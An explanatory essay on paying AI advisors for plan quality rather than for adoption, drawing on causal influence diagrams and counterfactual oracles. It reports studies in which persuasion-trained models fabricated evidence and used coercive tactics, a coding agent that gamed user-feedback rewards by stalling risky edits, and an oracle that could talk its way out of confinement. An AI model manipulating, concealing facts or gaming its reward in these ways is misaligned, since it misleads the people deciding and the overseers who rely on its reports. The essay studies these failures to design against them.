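# Paying an AI advisor for the quality of its plans, whether or not people adopt them

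## Three ways to pay an advisor, and what each rewards

An AI advisor is a system that proposes plans or makes forecasts and leaves others to act on them. For example, a hospital might ask one how to rearrange its night shifts. The principal is the person or body that receives the advice and decides what to do, and adoption is the principal's decision to carry out a proposed plan. Developers train the advisor by giving each output a number, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. "Pay" here means this reward, which need not involve money. When the reward depends on a judgement of quality, the evaluator is the person, model or procedure that makes the judgement.

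If an advisor's reward goes up whenever the principal accepts its plan, the advisor has an incentive to get its plans accepted. An incentive here means that some behaviour would raise the expected reward, whether or not a particular model has learned to exploit this. One proposed remedy is to reward the advisor for the quality of its plan, regardless of what the principal decides.

### Question-answering as a safety idea

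The worry about advice grew out of an older hope that an AI would be safe if it only answered questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with naming such a system an "oracle". In a December 2005 mailing-list message, Bostrom argued that someone who asked wise questions could use an oracle to make later steps safer, and that it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few such questions first than to build a friendly, world-transforming AI.

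Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, objected that an oracle still needs goals to decide how to think, and that the people who read its answers are not secure systems. A commenter on the post added that an oracle obviously has actuators, because it produces advice. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges even in this narrow design. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed that the AI could be perfectly confined and pointed out that a problem would remain, since "the AI can affect the world through its answers".

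### Persuading, concealing, manipulating

People use these words loosely, and a claim that some training scheme "stops manipulation" is hard to check until they come apart.

An advisor persuades when its message changes what the principal believes or does, whether through good reasons or other means. Researchers can measure this by comparing people who received the message with a group that didn't. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine such studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. Some participants discussed policy, finance or health with a model that had a covert goal, while others saw only static information cards. The researchers then compared changes in the two groups' beliefs and willingness to commit money.

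Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They counted manipulative cues in the transcripts and found that how often the model used them did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind, so manipulative tactics and influence have to be measured separately. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) likewise distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion by the process at work, but adds that in practice they often operate together.

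An advisor conceals when it knows a fact relevant to the decision and leaves the principal unaware of it. It can do this without lying, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of deception that covers true statements and strategic omission. An experimenter can test for concealment by varying whether the recipient already knows the fact. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) does this with a model playing a stock trader who has acted on a secret merger tip and must later say whether it received inside information. With no payoff either way, a Gemma model's preference for hiding the tip was on average 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it, and a Qwen model's was 13 points higher. The differences were 59 and 25 points when the question had a positive framing, but only 8 and 1 when it had a negative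 framing.

The categories overlap, and Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation. The categories still need separate tests, because an advisor can pressure a principal hard while disclosing every fact, or leave out an awkward fact while sounding reasonable.

### Adoption, results, quality

A plan is worth *q* if the principal carries it out and nothing otherwise. The probability of adoption, *a*, depends on the plan and on the message that comes with it. If the advisor is paid for adoption, its expected pay is *a*, or some multiple of it. If it is paid for realised results, its expected pay is *a* × *q*. If it is paid for quality, its pay is *q*, or the evaluator's best estimate of it, whether or not anyone adopts the plan.

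Suppose the hospital's advisor has two plans. Plan A is worth 10, but it upsets old routines, so the managers would adopt it only 30% of the time. Plan B is worth 4, and they would adopt it 90% of the time.

| Pay for | Expected reward | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | *a* | 0.3 | **0.9** |
| Realised results | *a* × *q* | 3.0 | **3.6** |
| Plan quality | *q* | **10** | 4 |

Pay for adoption favours B, and would favour a worthless plan over both if the managers took it up 95% of the time. Results pay is more tempting, because it looks like paying for what the hospital actually gets. And as long as the managers' habits stay fixed, the hospital does get more on average from an advisor that proposes B. Switching to quality pay costs it 0.6 per occasion. What it gains is sight of plan A. Training on results would push the advisor to stop mentioning A at all, and managers who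 never hear of A have no chance to discover that their reluctance was a mistake. (The balance tips at an adoption rate of 36%. Above that, A earns more under results pay too.)

Suppose the advisor also chooses how to word its message. Plan A carries some risk of a dispute with the night staff, which the figure of 10 already takes into account, and leaving that risk out of the message would raise A's adoption from 30% to 60%. Under results pay, the omission would double the expected reward from 3 to 6, so the advisor gains from slanting the message even though the plan is good. The incentive is stronger for better plans, because each extra percentage point of adoption adds 0.1 to the expected reward for A but only 0.04 for B. Under quality pay, the advisor earns 10 whether or not the message mentions the risk, provided the omission does not change the evaluator's score.

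On these numbers, the hospital comes out ahead for having been misled, but only if the 10 is correct and complete. The managers may have held back because of something the score leaves out, such as a promise to the staff, and the slanted message disables the one check that would have caught it. Results pay does have an advantage over adoption pay when a plan would do harm. If a plan is worth −5, an advisor paid on results loses by getting it adopted, while one paid on adoption still gains.

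Paying an advisor for adoption also discourages some of the most useful things it can do, including asking questions that delay the user's agreement. For example, Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research group, proposes that an advisor facing an unusually consequential question should ask whether the user needs more time, more information or more people involved.

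### What happens when training rewards influence

The arithmetic shows only that slanting would increase an advisor's reward, not that models learn to do it. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in cases from the records of London's Old Bailey court. A larger model played the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a prosecutor invented a fact. After three exchanges, the prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability of conviction minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, regardless of how the prosecutor had persuaded the juror.

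Training increased the models' influence. Against a stubborn juror who began at a 10% probability of conviction, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, close to the ceiling of 0.9. The number of distinct misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%, out of a list of eleven that included false information, misrepresentation, threats and "belief coercion", such as "I urge you to update your belief". Fabrications rose more than fourfold, from about one per game to more than six against the stubborn juror. The models also fabricated more when selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice, two settings in which they had not been trained.

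Honest methods also worked. Wei and colleagues looked at 8,800 games and found that logical appeals, like several of the misaligned tactics, were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish honest tactics from misaligned ones, and training amplified whichever were easy to find. Some of what looks like lying happened because the models had become worse at telling true claims from false ones. When the researchers showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether they were true, later versions accepted more of the same claims than earlier versions did.

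The attempted fixes are instructive for anyone who hopes to keep influence in the reward and tidy up around it:

- Describing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt cut misaligned tactics by 6.2% and 13.8% before training began. Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations cut them further. Both effects faded under the unchanged reward, and the models' reasoning showed that they knew which tactics were off limits while using them anyway.
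- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic, with the guidance kept in the prompt, cut their number by 56.7% and 55.3%. Three tactics were then enough to cancel the largest possible gain against the stubborn juror. The price was weaker persuasion.
- Adding clean demonstrations from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, to the guidance and penalties gave the best balance, with reductions of 72.1% and 60.5%. Coercion fell more than distortion did.
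- Training the models to spot fabrications made them nearly perfect at spotting fabrications. They used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

The same model served as the juror and as the auditor that labelled the tactics, and no human heard the arguments. The prosecutors were also assigned their side, so the experiment is evidence about how an advisor would argue for a plan, but not about which plan it would pick. Still, other experiments point the same way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

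Some researchers openly reward adoption to build better persuaders. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave their model +3 when a simulated listener accepted a proposal, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for a refusal. The reward also included scores for the model's strategy and changes in the listener's attitude, but it did not depend on how good the proposal was. In scenarios that included healthcare and financial advice, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best model without such training.

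Real people are sometimes harder to persuade than simulated ones. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT found its advice far more convincing than others found a human partner's. They gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, but the differences were not statistically significant. ChatGPT had not been instructed to push participants in any direction, however. The models in Akbulut and colleagues' studies had been, and they did shift both beliefs and behaviour. Because people don't automatically adopt advice, an advisor paid for adoption would have room to get better at persuading them.

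### A product trained on acceptance

Pay for adoption is already in commercial use. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained the model on users' choices, when it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Their illustrative reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when it estimates that *p* is at least 0.25. The actual reward is more complicated and depends on the suggestion's length, among other things. The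 resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Under the same formula, the hospital's plan A earns 0.05 and plan B earns 0.65. This matters little for Tab, because a suggestion is usually a short piece of code that the programmer can read in full before accepting. That leaves hardly any room for a sales pitch, so acceptance is a fair proxy for usefulness. The proxy gets worse as the advice gets longer and harder to check.

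Cursor had a different problem when it extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer, using rewards based on users' responses (similar to the thumbs-up ratings that chatbots collect). Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. Its engineers argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each such trick ends up as a bug report. That seems right for tricks that users or engineers can see, but they can't see a well-made omission.

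### The plan nobody carries out

Quality pay requires a value for *q*, and the obvious way to get one is to carry out the plan and measure the result. If the principal turns the plan down, there is usually no result to measure.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases the defendant. Learning from the accepted cases alone can go badly wrong. In one small example from the paper, every case that the rule accepts turns out well. With no evidence from the rejected cases to counter this, training pushes the model's parameter to its upper limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke meet the same obstacle in their design for a counterfactual oracle, an AI that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Asking it whether a medical treatment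 will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment on those occasions.

The usual solution is to grade the written plan without carrying it out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, rewarding each plan for the share of items it satisfied on a checklist drawn from a published paper on the same problem. The grader was a frozen copy of the original model that could see the checklist. Nobody ran the experiments, and the reward didn't depend on whether anyone chose to run them, so this is a nearly pure case of rewarding quality. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. *PaperGym* (2026) similarly uses checklist scores to train research planning. Goel and colleagues say that implementing the plan would be the ideal evaluation, but that this is mostly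 infeasible for open-ended questions.

Evaluations made on paper can be far off, as the rare cases where someone paid for the implementation show. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea, written by either a human expert or an AI agent. On paper, reviewers had scored the AI's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the humans' at 4.8. After execution, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the humans' stayed at 4.8. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems. But scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most comparisons, which is a problem for anyone evaluating a plan on paper, whether a human or an AI wrote it. In the hospital example, the managers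 turn plan A down 70% of the time, and each time the 10 has to come from somebody's estimate.

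## When cutting the link to adoption removes the incentive

Under quality pay, the hospital's advisor earned 10 for plan A whatever the managers decided, so it had nothing to gain by persuading them to adopt the plan. A little algebra shows why, and what the argument assumes.

The advisor chooses a plan *p* and a message *m* to go with it. Let *s* be the facts that determine how well the plan would do, and suppose the reward is a fixed formula *f*(*p*, *s*), with the plan and those facts as its only inputs. The expected reward is then

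E[reward | *p*, *m*] = Σ Pr(*s*) × *f*(*p*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all the ways the facts might turn out, and Pr(*s*) is the probability of each, given what the advisor knows. The message appears on the left and nowhere on the right. The probability of adoption, *a*, doesn't appear at all, so a message that doubles *a* leaves the expected reward exactly where it was.

The argument fails if the reward formula takes the decision as an input, as results pay does when it gives nothing for a plan that the managers reject. It also fails if the decision changes the facts. The formula must then use Pr(*s* | decision) instead of Pr(*s*), so the message affects the reward by affecting the decision.

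### Drawing the paths

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find easily overlooked routes by which a decision affects the facts. These diagrams show a decision problem as points joined by arrows. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), rectangles stand for what the agent decides, octagons for what it is trying to maximize, and circles for everything else. An arrow means that changing the point where it starts can change the point where it ends. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides.

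Their running example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to improve their fitness. In the diagram, calorie intake and physical activity both have arrows to fitness. Physical activity also has an arrow to the step count on a fitness tracker, and a dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation because the system can't observe the activity itself. The diagram shows what can affect what, but not by how much.

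For an advisor paid on results, the important path is message → decision → world → reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give an exact test of whether an agent gains from steering something along such a path. Take the agent's best choice and work out its expected reward. Then work it out again, pretending that one variable, X, had responded to some different choice while everything else stayed as it was. The agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of choosing, this changes the expected reward in some situation that can actually arise. (*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the longer name "instrumental control incentive".)

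In the hospital case, the advisor's best message for plan A under results pay left out the risk of a dispute and earned the advisor a reward of 6. If the managers had decided as though the message mentioned the risk, the reward would have been 3, so the advisor has a control incentive on their decision. Under quality pay, the reward is 10 in both cases.

To have a control incentive, an agent must be able to influence what it wants to change. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it.

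Carey and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the reward. Without such a path, either the choice can't change X or X can't change the reward, so pretending that X had responded to a different choice doesn't affect the reward. For diagrams with such a path, they construct an example in which the choice is 0 or 1 and each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the reward equals the choice. The best choice is 1, and pretending that X had responded to a 0 lowers the reward to 0.

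So a path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. Cutting an arrow to remove the path is attractive because it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, so the hospital's developers needn't find out how persuadable the managers are.

Developers have to leave the arrow from message to decision in place and cut a different one, since advice that can't affect a decision is useless. Carey and colleagues reason the same way about a social media algorithm that selects posts to get clicks. The posts change users' opinions, and the opinions change what users click on. There is little anyone can do about the first link, but developers can cut the second by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a model of users' *original* opinions would predict. The prediction must exclude the effect of changed opinions, so the developers might train the model on users who each saw only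 one post.

| Pay for | Path to look for | Arrow to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | message → decision → reward | decision → reward |
| Realised results | message → decision → world → reward | world → reward, for any part of the world that the decision can change |
| An evaluator's score | message → evaluator → reward | message → evaluator, or at least the part that the wording can sway |

A counterfactual oracle deals with the results path differently, by hiding the answer on the occasions that count towards the reward.

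### Advice about the rain

The separation is easiest to build when the relevant facts come to light whatever the principal does. Suppose a farmer asks every evening whether to irrigate a field overnight. In the morning a rain gauge shows whether it rained, and nothing she did could have changed that. The developers draw up a table beforehand of what each action is worth in each kind of weather. They then pay the advisor the value of the action it recommended, in the weather that occurred. With invented figures:

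| Recommended action | Dry night | Rainy night | Expected score at a 30% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 8 | 5 | **7.1** |
| Wait | 2 | 8 | 3.8 |

If the advisor recommends irrigating but the farmer waits and the night is dry, the farm gets 2. The advisor gets 8, which is what the farm would have got by following the advice. When the chance of rain is *r*, irrigating scores 8 − 3*r* on average and waiting scores 2 + 6*r*. The advisor therefore does best by recommending irrigation whenever *r* is below two-thirds, which is also when irrigating is best for the farm.

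Now suppose the advisor can choose its wording when it recommends irrigating. The farmer irrigates half the time if the message mentions the 30% chance of rain and 80% of the time if it doesn't. When she doesn't irrigate, she waits. Under results pay, leaving out the rain raises the advisor's expected reward from 5.45 to 6.44. Under the table, the expected reward is 7.1 whether or not the message mentions rain.

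Some familiar kinds of machine learning already have this structure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives as examples supervised learning, where the correct labels don't depend on the model's answers, and theorem proving, where a computer can check a proposed proof.

Most plans are different. Like the hospital's new shifts, they produce nothing to measure unless somebody carries them out. Sometimes the advice also changes the facts. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt and scares off the investors who were keeping the company in business. Even the irrigation table could fail this way if the advisor served every farm in a valley, because the value of irrigating would then depend on how many other farmers had followed the same advice and drawn water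 from the reservoir.

Other plans take too long to judge by their outcomes. Everitt and colleagues note that waiting for the outcome of a plan to give the world a healthy climate in 100 years would be far too slow for training, and that following bad advice in the meantime would be harmful.

The table also has to be accurate. Agronomists can measure other fields to find out how much a dry night harms an unwatered one, but a one-off reorganisation of a hospital has no comparable cases to measure.

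### Persuasion, concealment and manipulation

Under the irrigation score, the advisor gains nothing by persuading the farmer, so it has no more reason to explain itself clearly than to slant the message. A principal who wants good explanations has to reward them separately, with a score that doesn't depend on whether they convince anyone.

Concealment is harder to deal with. The table scores only the recommended action, and the advisor's message doesn't affect the rain gauge's reading. The advisor therefore earns the same whether it reports a 30% chance of rain, reports a 5% chance or leaves the figure out, so it has no incentive to hide the true figure or to give it.

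The advisor may still have an incentive to leave out risks if the evaluator reads its message. The figure of 10 for plan A already allowed for the risk of a dispute with the night staff. Suppose an evaluator who hadn't heard of the risk would give the plan 13. If the evaluator works from the same text as the managers, the advisor earns 3 more by leaving the risk out, even though its pay doesn't depend on adoption. The omission is meant to influence the evaluator, but it misleads the managers too. An evaluator who learned of the risk independently would give 10 either way, though the text's style or emphasis might still sway the score.

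*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) bases a theory of paid advice on this distinction. A report should influence the principal's decision but "must not write its own answer key".

Manipulation poses a further problem, because people's beliefs can be harmed even when no one gains from it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Removing an agent's incentive to control something delicate makes the agent safe only if the thing is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

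Their experiment shows what happens without stability. In a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever the service showed them. The researchers chose which recommendation systems to copy and which to discard using a score calculated as though users' preferences had not responded to the recommendations. One version held preferences at their starting values, and another simulated how they would have changed under random recommendations. The method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Accurate systems kept showing people the same topics, which made preferences drift faster, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, an Alignment Forum post about these methods, argued that if every available post changes people's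 opinions, showing posts will change their opinions however the algorithm chooses among them.

An advisor could have a similar effect on the hospital's managers. If it framed every staffing question as a matter of cost, they might gradually stop considering anything else when making staffing decisions, even though the advisor was not rewarded for causing this.

### Indifferent, not averse

Even a perfect separation only makes the advisor indifferent to persuading people. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but somebody is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues' agent evaluates its options as though the person will stay on the path, so it sees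 no benefit in pushing and takes the long route. But if the agent sometimes moves at random, and one of those moves happens to knock the person into the river, it takes the short route. Similarly, the irrigation advisor has no reason to mislead the farmer, but it also has no reason to correct her if she has misunderstood.

If the advisor is indifferent, any other interest in the decision can determine what it does, however small. Suppose the developers add a bonus of 0.1 whenever the farmer follows the advice, as a rough measure of customer satisfaction. On a night with a 30% chance of rain, recommending the wrong action lowers the advisor's reward by 3.3, so the bonus can't change its recommendation. But leaving out the chance of rain carries no penalty and raises the expected bonus from 0.05 to 0.08, so even this tiny gain gives the advisor a reason to leave it out.

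An advisor's margin is how much more it earns from honest advice than from the alternatives. Under Della Penna's general condition, the advisor stays honest if this margin is greater than the most it could gain from swaying the decision, plus an allowance for leakage, which is the degree to which the advisor's own report can shift the label used to score it. The rain gauge has no leakage, so the recommendation easily meets this condition, but the wording fails it because its margin is zero.

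Higher pay doesn't help here. Multiplying every score in the table by ten turns 3.3 into 33 and leaves zero unchanged. Higher pay also doesn't overcome leakage, because the gain from shifting the label grows with the pay.

The recommendation's margin is 6 − 9*r*, which falls to 0.15 when the chance of rain is 65%, so a smaller outside interest can change the recommendation when the decision is close. That is tolerable, because on those nights the farmer also loses little by doing the wrong thing. The harm from slanted wording has no such limit. The farmer may know about a cracked pipe that the table leaves out, and an honest figure for the rain might have persuaded her to wait.

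For honesty to earn more than dishonesty, the developers have to add a term to the reward. They could score the stated chance of rain against the actual weather, or deduct points for each omission that an audit finds. The penalties in the Old Bailey experiment worked this way, but they had to compete with a direct reward for persuasion. Here the added term would only have to outweigh whatever stray interests remain, including any motives the model has kept from earlier training.

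### Plans that nobody would carry out

Once the principal's reluctance no longer affects the reward, nothing keeps the advisor's plans close to what people would accept. On LessWrong, Gregory (2023), in *Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)*, proposed training an AI to write out its reasoning as a graph, and scoring the graph for accurate facts, sound logic and completeness, whether or not anyone acted on it. A graph that recommended killing all humans would score no lower if its reasoning was sound. Other systems would then add the expected consequences, check the logic and remove harmful steps before any plan was carried out. Gregory argued that such an AI scores higher by stating a dangerous plan openly than by disguising it to get it approved.

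Raemon, one of the site's moderators, replied that if the AI doesn't help the world through the most dangerous period of AI development, "you've either built a very expensive rock" or slightly advanced the technology without solving the hard parts of the problem. Another commenter, noggin-scratcher, pointed out that removing harmful actions requires a system that can reliably recognize them, which is most of what anyone is trying to build.

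Gregory strengthened the first objection. A sufficiently intelligent AI might find that the highest-scoring plan is always one that people would refuse to carry out. If people then filter their questions to get usable answers, the AI gains by getting them to ask the questions that bring it higher rewards, whose answers they won't act on. It could also gain if the dangerous actions had already taken place.

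The advisor's answer can affect which question it gets next, and so its next reward. This path doesn't pass through adoption, so separating pay from adoption leaves it intact. Drawing up the list of questions before training starts would cut the path, but then nobody could follow up on a surprising answer.

As a possible solution, Gregory suggested rewarding weaker plans as well. The AI would offer its best plan, then one with half the expected value, then one with half of that, down to some minimum. In the example, a plan worth 100 kills everyone, a plan worth 50 kills a small number of people, and a plan worth 25 kills nobody. The AI receives 300, as though each plan had been worth 100, and people carry out the safe one.

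Asking for more than one plan is a good idea. If the hospital's managers see both plans, adopt A 30% of the time, and otherwise consider B with their usual 90% chance of accepting it, the hospital gets 3 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 5.52 on average, compared with 3.6 from an advisor that proposes only B. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, suggested a similar idea, a narrower tool that would estimate the risks of a wide variety of options while people could still safely oversee it.

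The halving rule is the weak part. A plan can be worth a quarter as much as another and still be harmful. If the top plan is worth 100, the rule also gives the AI no reason to look for a harmless plan worth 80, because the other plans on the list have to be worth 50 and 25. Since the total reward is a multiple of the top plan's value, the AI would put most of its effort into that plan, which nobody intends to use. Gregory later added that the strategy would probably produce a "very underpowered" system.

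Gregory's next idea was better. He proposed asking the AI the same question twice, first without restrictions and then with them, and rewarding both answers. The AI then has a reason to find the best plan that people can use. Gregory worried that the second plan might sound safe but lead to the same dangerous outcome. I share that concern, because the restrictions help only to the extent that someone can check whether a plan meets them.

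It also matters who decides what counts as acceptable. If a plan passes when the managers agree to it, the advisor's message can again affect its reward by changing their decision. The developers could instead use a prediction of what the managers would have accepted before hearing from the advisor, much as Carey and colleagues would reward predicted clicks. But this would count against plan A, because the plan upsets old routines. A written list of restrictions, fixed in advance, could rule out plans that break contracts or cut legally required rest without excluding plan A.

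## Rewarding answers only when nobody reads them

The rain gauge gives the same reading whatever advice the farmer receives. But investors who read a forecast of a company's profits may change what the company earns. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual oracle for forecasts like this, and it earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

The starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement, which would give it the highest possible reward. If the oracle receives its reward after people have read the answer, it will give that answer. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer removes this motive, but an oracle that is never rewarded for accuracy has no reason to be accurate.

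### From question to reward

The procedure has five steps:

1. The operators ask for the value of some quantity *F* that they can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. They also fix the source from which an automatic system will read the true figure.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*, which goes straight into sealed storage.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure, *E*, has a small probability, say 1%.
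4. If the draw comes up "erase", nobody ever sees the answer. The automatic system waits for the true value of *F*, compares it with *o* and pays the reward.
5. Otherwise the oracle gets zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do people read the answer.

Each question is one episode, the period of interaction over which the oracle's reward adds up. The episode ends before anyone can act on the answer.

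The reward is

R = I_E × S(*F*, *o*)

where I_E is 1 if erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, a payment for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign in front.

Since the oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, its expected reward is the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. Write μ for the expected value of *F* given erasure. With the squared-error rule,

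E[R | *o*] = Pr(*E*) × [−Var(*F* | *E*) − (μ − *o*)²]

Nobody reads an erased answer, so *o* can't change either μ or the variance of *F*. The oracle can affect only the term (μ − *o*)², which it makes zero by answering *o* = μ = E(*F* | *E*), the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so the best answer is the same whether erasure is rare or common. If people could read the answer before scoring, μ and the variance would both depend on *o*, and the oracle might gain by pushing events towards whatever was easiest to predict.

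The argument also holds only if the oracle can neither influence nor foresee the draw. Under the squared-error rule, an erased answer scores zero at best, so an oracle that could influence the draw would usually earn more by getting its answer read. An oracle that could foresee the draw could forecast carefully when its answer would be erased and write anything the rest of the time.

Everitt and colleagues represent the design as two copies of the world. In the actual world, people read the oracle's answer and react to it, while in the other copy nobody reads it. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

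The operators can use one erasure to score many answers, because they can add up the scores. The design does not limit the length of an answer.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecast, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. When people do see it, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, and the profit is 0.7 times that baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast.

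Company 20 has a baseline of 6. The table shows what happens to its profit under different published forecasts.

| Published forecast | Resulting profit | Shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle's best answer is 6. If investors read it, the company makes 7.8, and the forecast looks wrong. The only forecast that comes true after publication is 10.5, the solution of *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. A forecaster trained on published results would raise its forecasts towards 10.5, because any lower forecast leads to a profit higher than the one it predicted.

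The oracle in the experiment was a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that took a company's identity and returned a number. It learned only from erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted its error during training. The error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published forecasts did not, because the network was still predicting what would have happened without publication. A perfectly trained network's published forecasts would miss by 0.3 times the baseline, which gives an average squared error of about 19 if every company comes up equally often.

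So the network learned the answer given by the algebra, even though people read most of its forecasts. However, the experiment provides little evidence about safety, because a network that can only return one number for each of 26 companies can't write a message to manipulate anyone.

### A forecast for a world without the forecast

The second error curve shows an awkward mismatch between the answer, which describes a world in which nobody reads it, and the people who ask the question, who will read it. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that this makes it the answer to the wrong question. People consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn, so the premise that they never learn the answer is false.

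Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would come true by discouraging everyone, and 0.9 would come true by encouraging them. An answer of 0.8 would also come true, but only precariously. An oracle whose forecast must hold after publication has to choose among the three, and its choice helps determine her future. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values by a rule fixed in advance, so that it has nothing to choose. In simple cases the set is the range from the no-information forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast reached by asking repeatedly. For company 20 that would be 6 to 10.5.

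How much the objection matters depends on why someone is asking. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will fail this winter, the useful answer describes what would happen if nobody were warned. Holtman (2021) makes this point more generally in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*: people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would have trouble answering the engineer, because a credible warning would lead to repairs and a reassuring answer might leave the bridge to fall. But knowing whether she would succeed without a forecast may tell the founder little about her prospects with one.

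*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version with no reward, in which a system predicts the next observation in a sequence and receives a special message whenever its prediction is going to be erased. The operators can ask for one forecast with that message and another without it, and the difference measures how much publication could move the result. For company 20, the forecast would be 6 with the message and 10.5 without it. But the comparison requires people to run the ordinary predictor, which favors self-fulfilling answers, and read its output.

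### Trying a plan without seeing the advice

Advice about plans raises a more practical problem, because someone has to try the plan without having read the advice. If the forecast for a medical treatment is erased, doctors need some other reason to try the treatment, such as a clinical trial that assigns patients at random. When Armstrong ran a contest for questions to put to such oracles, he had to remind entrants that every question must come with an automated way to check the answer.

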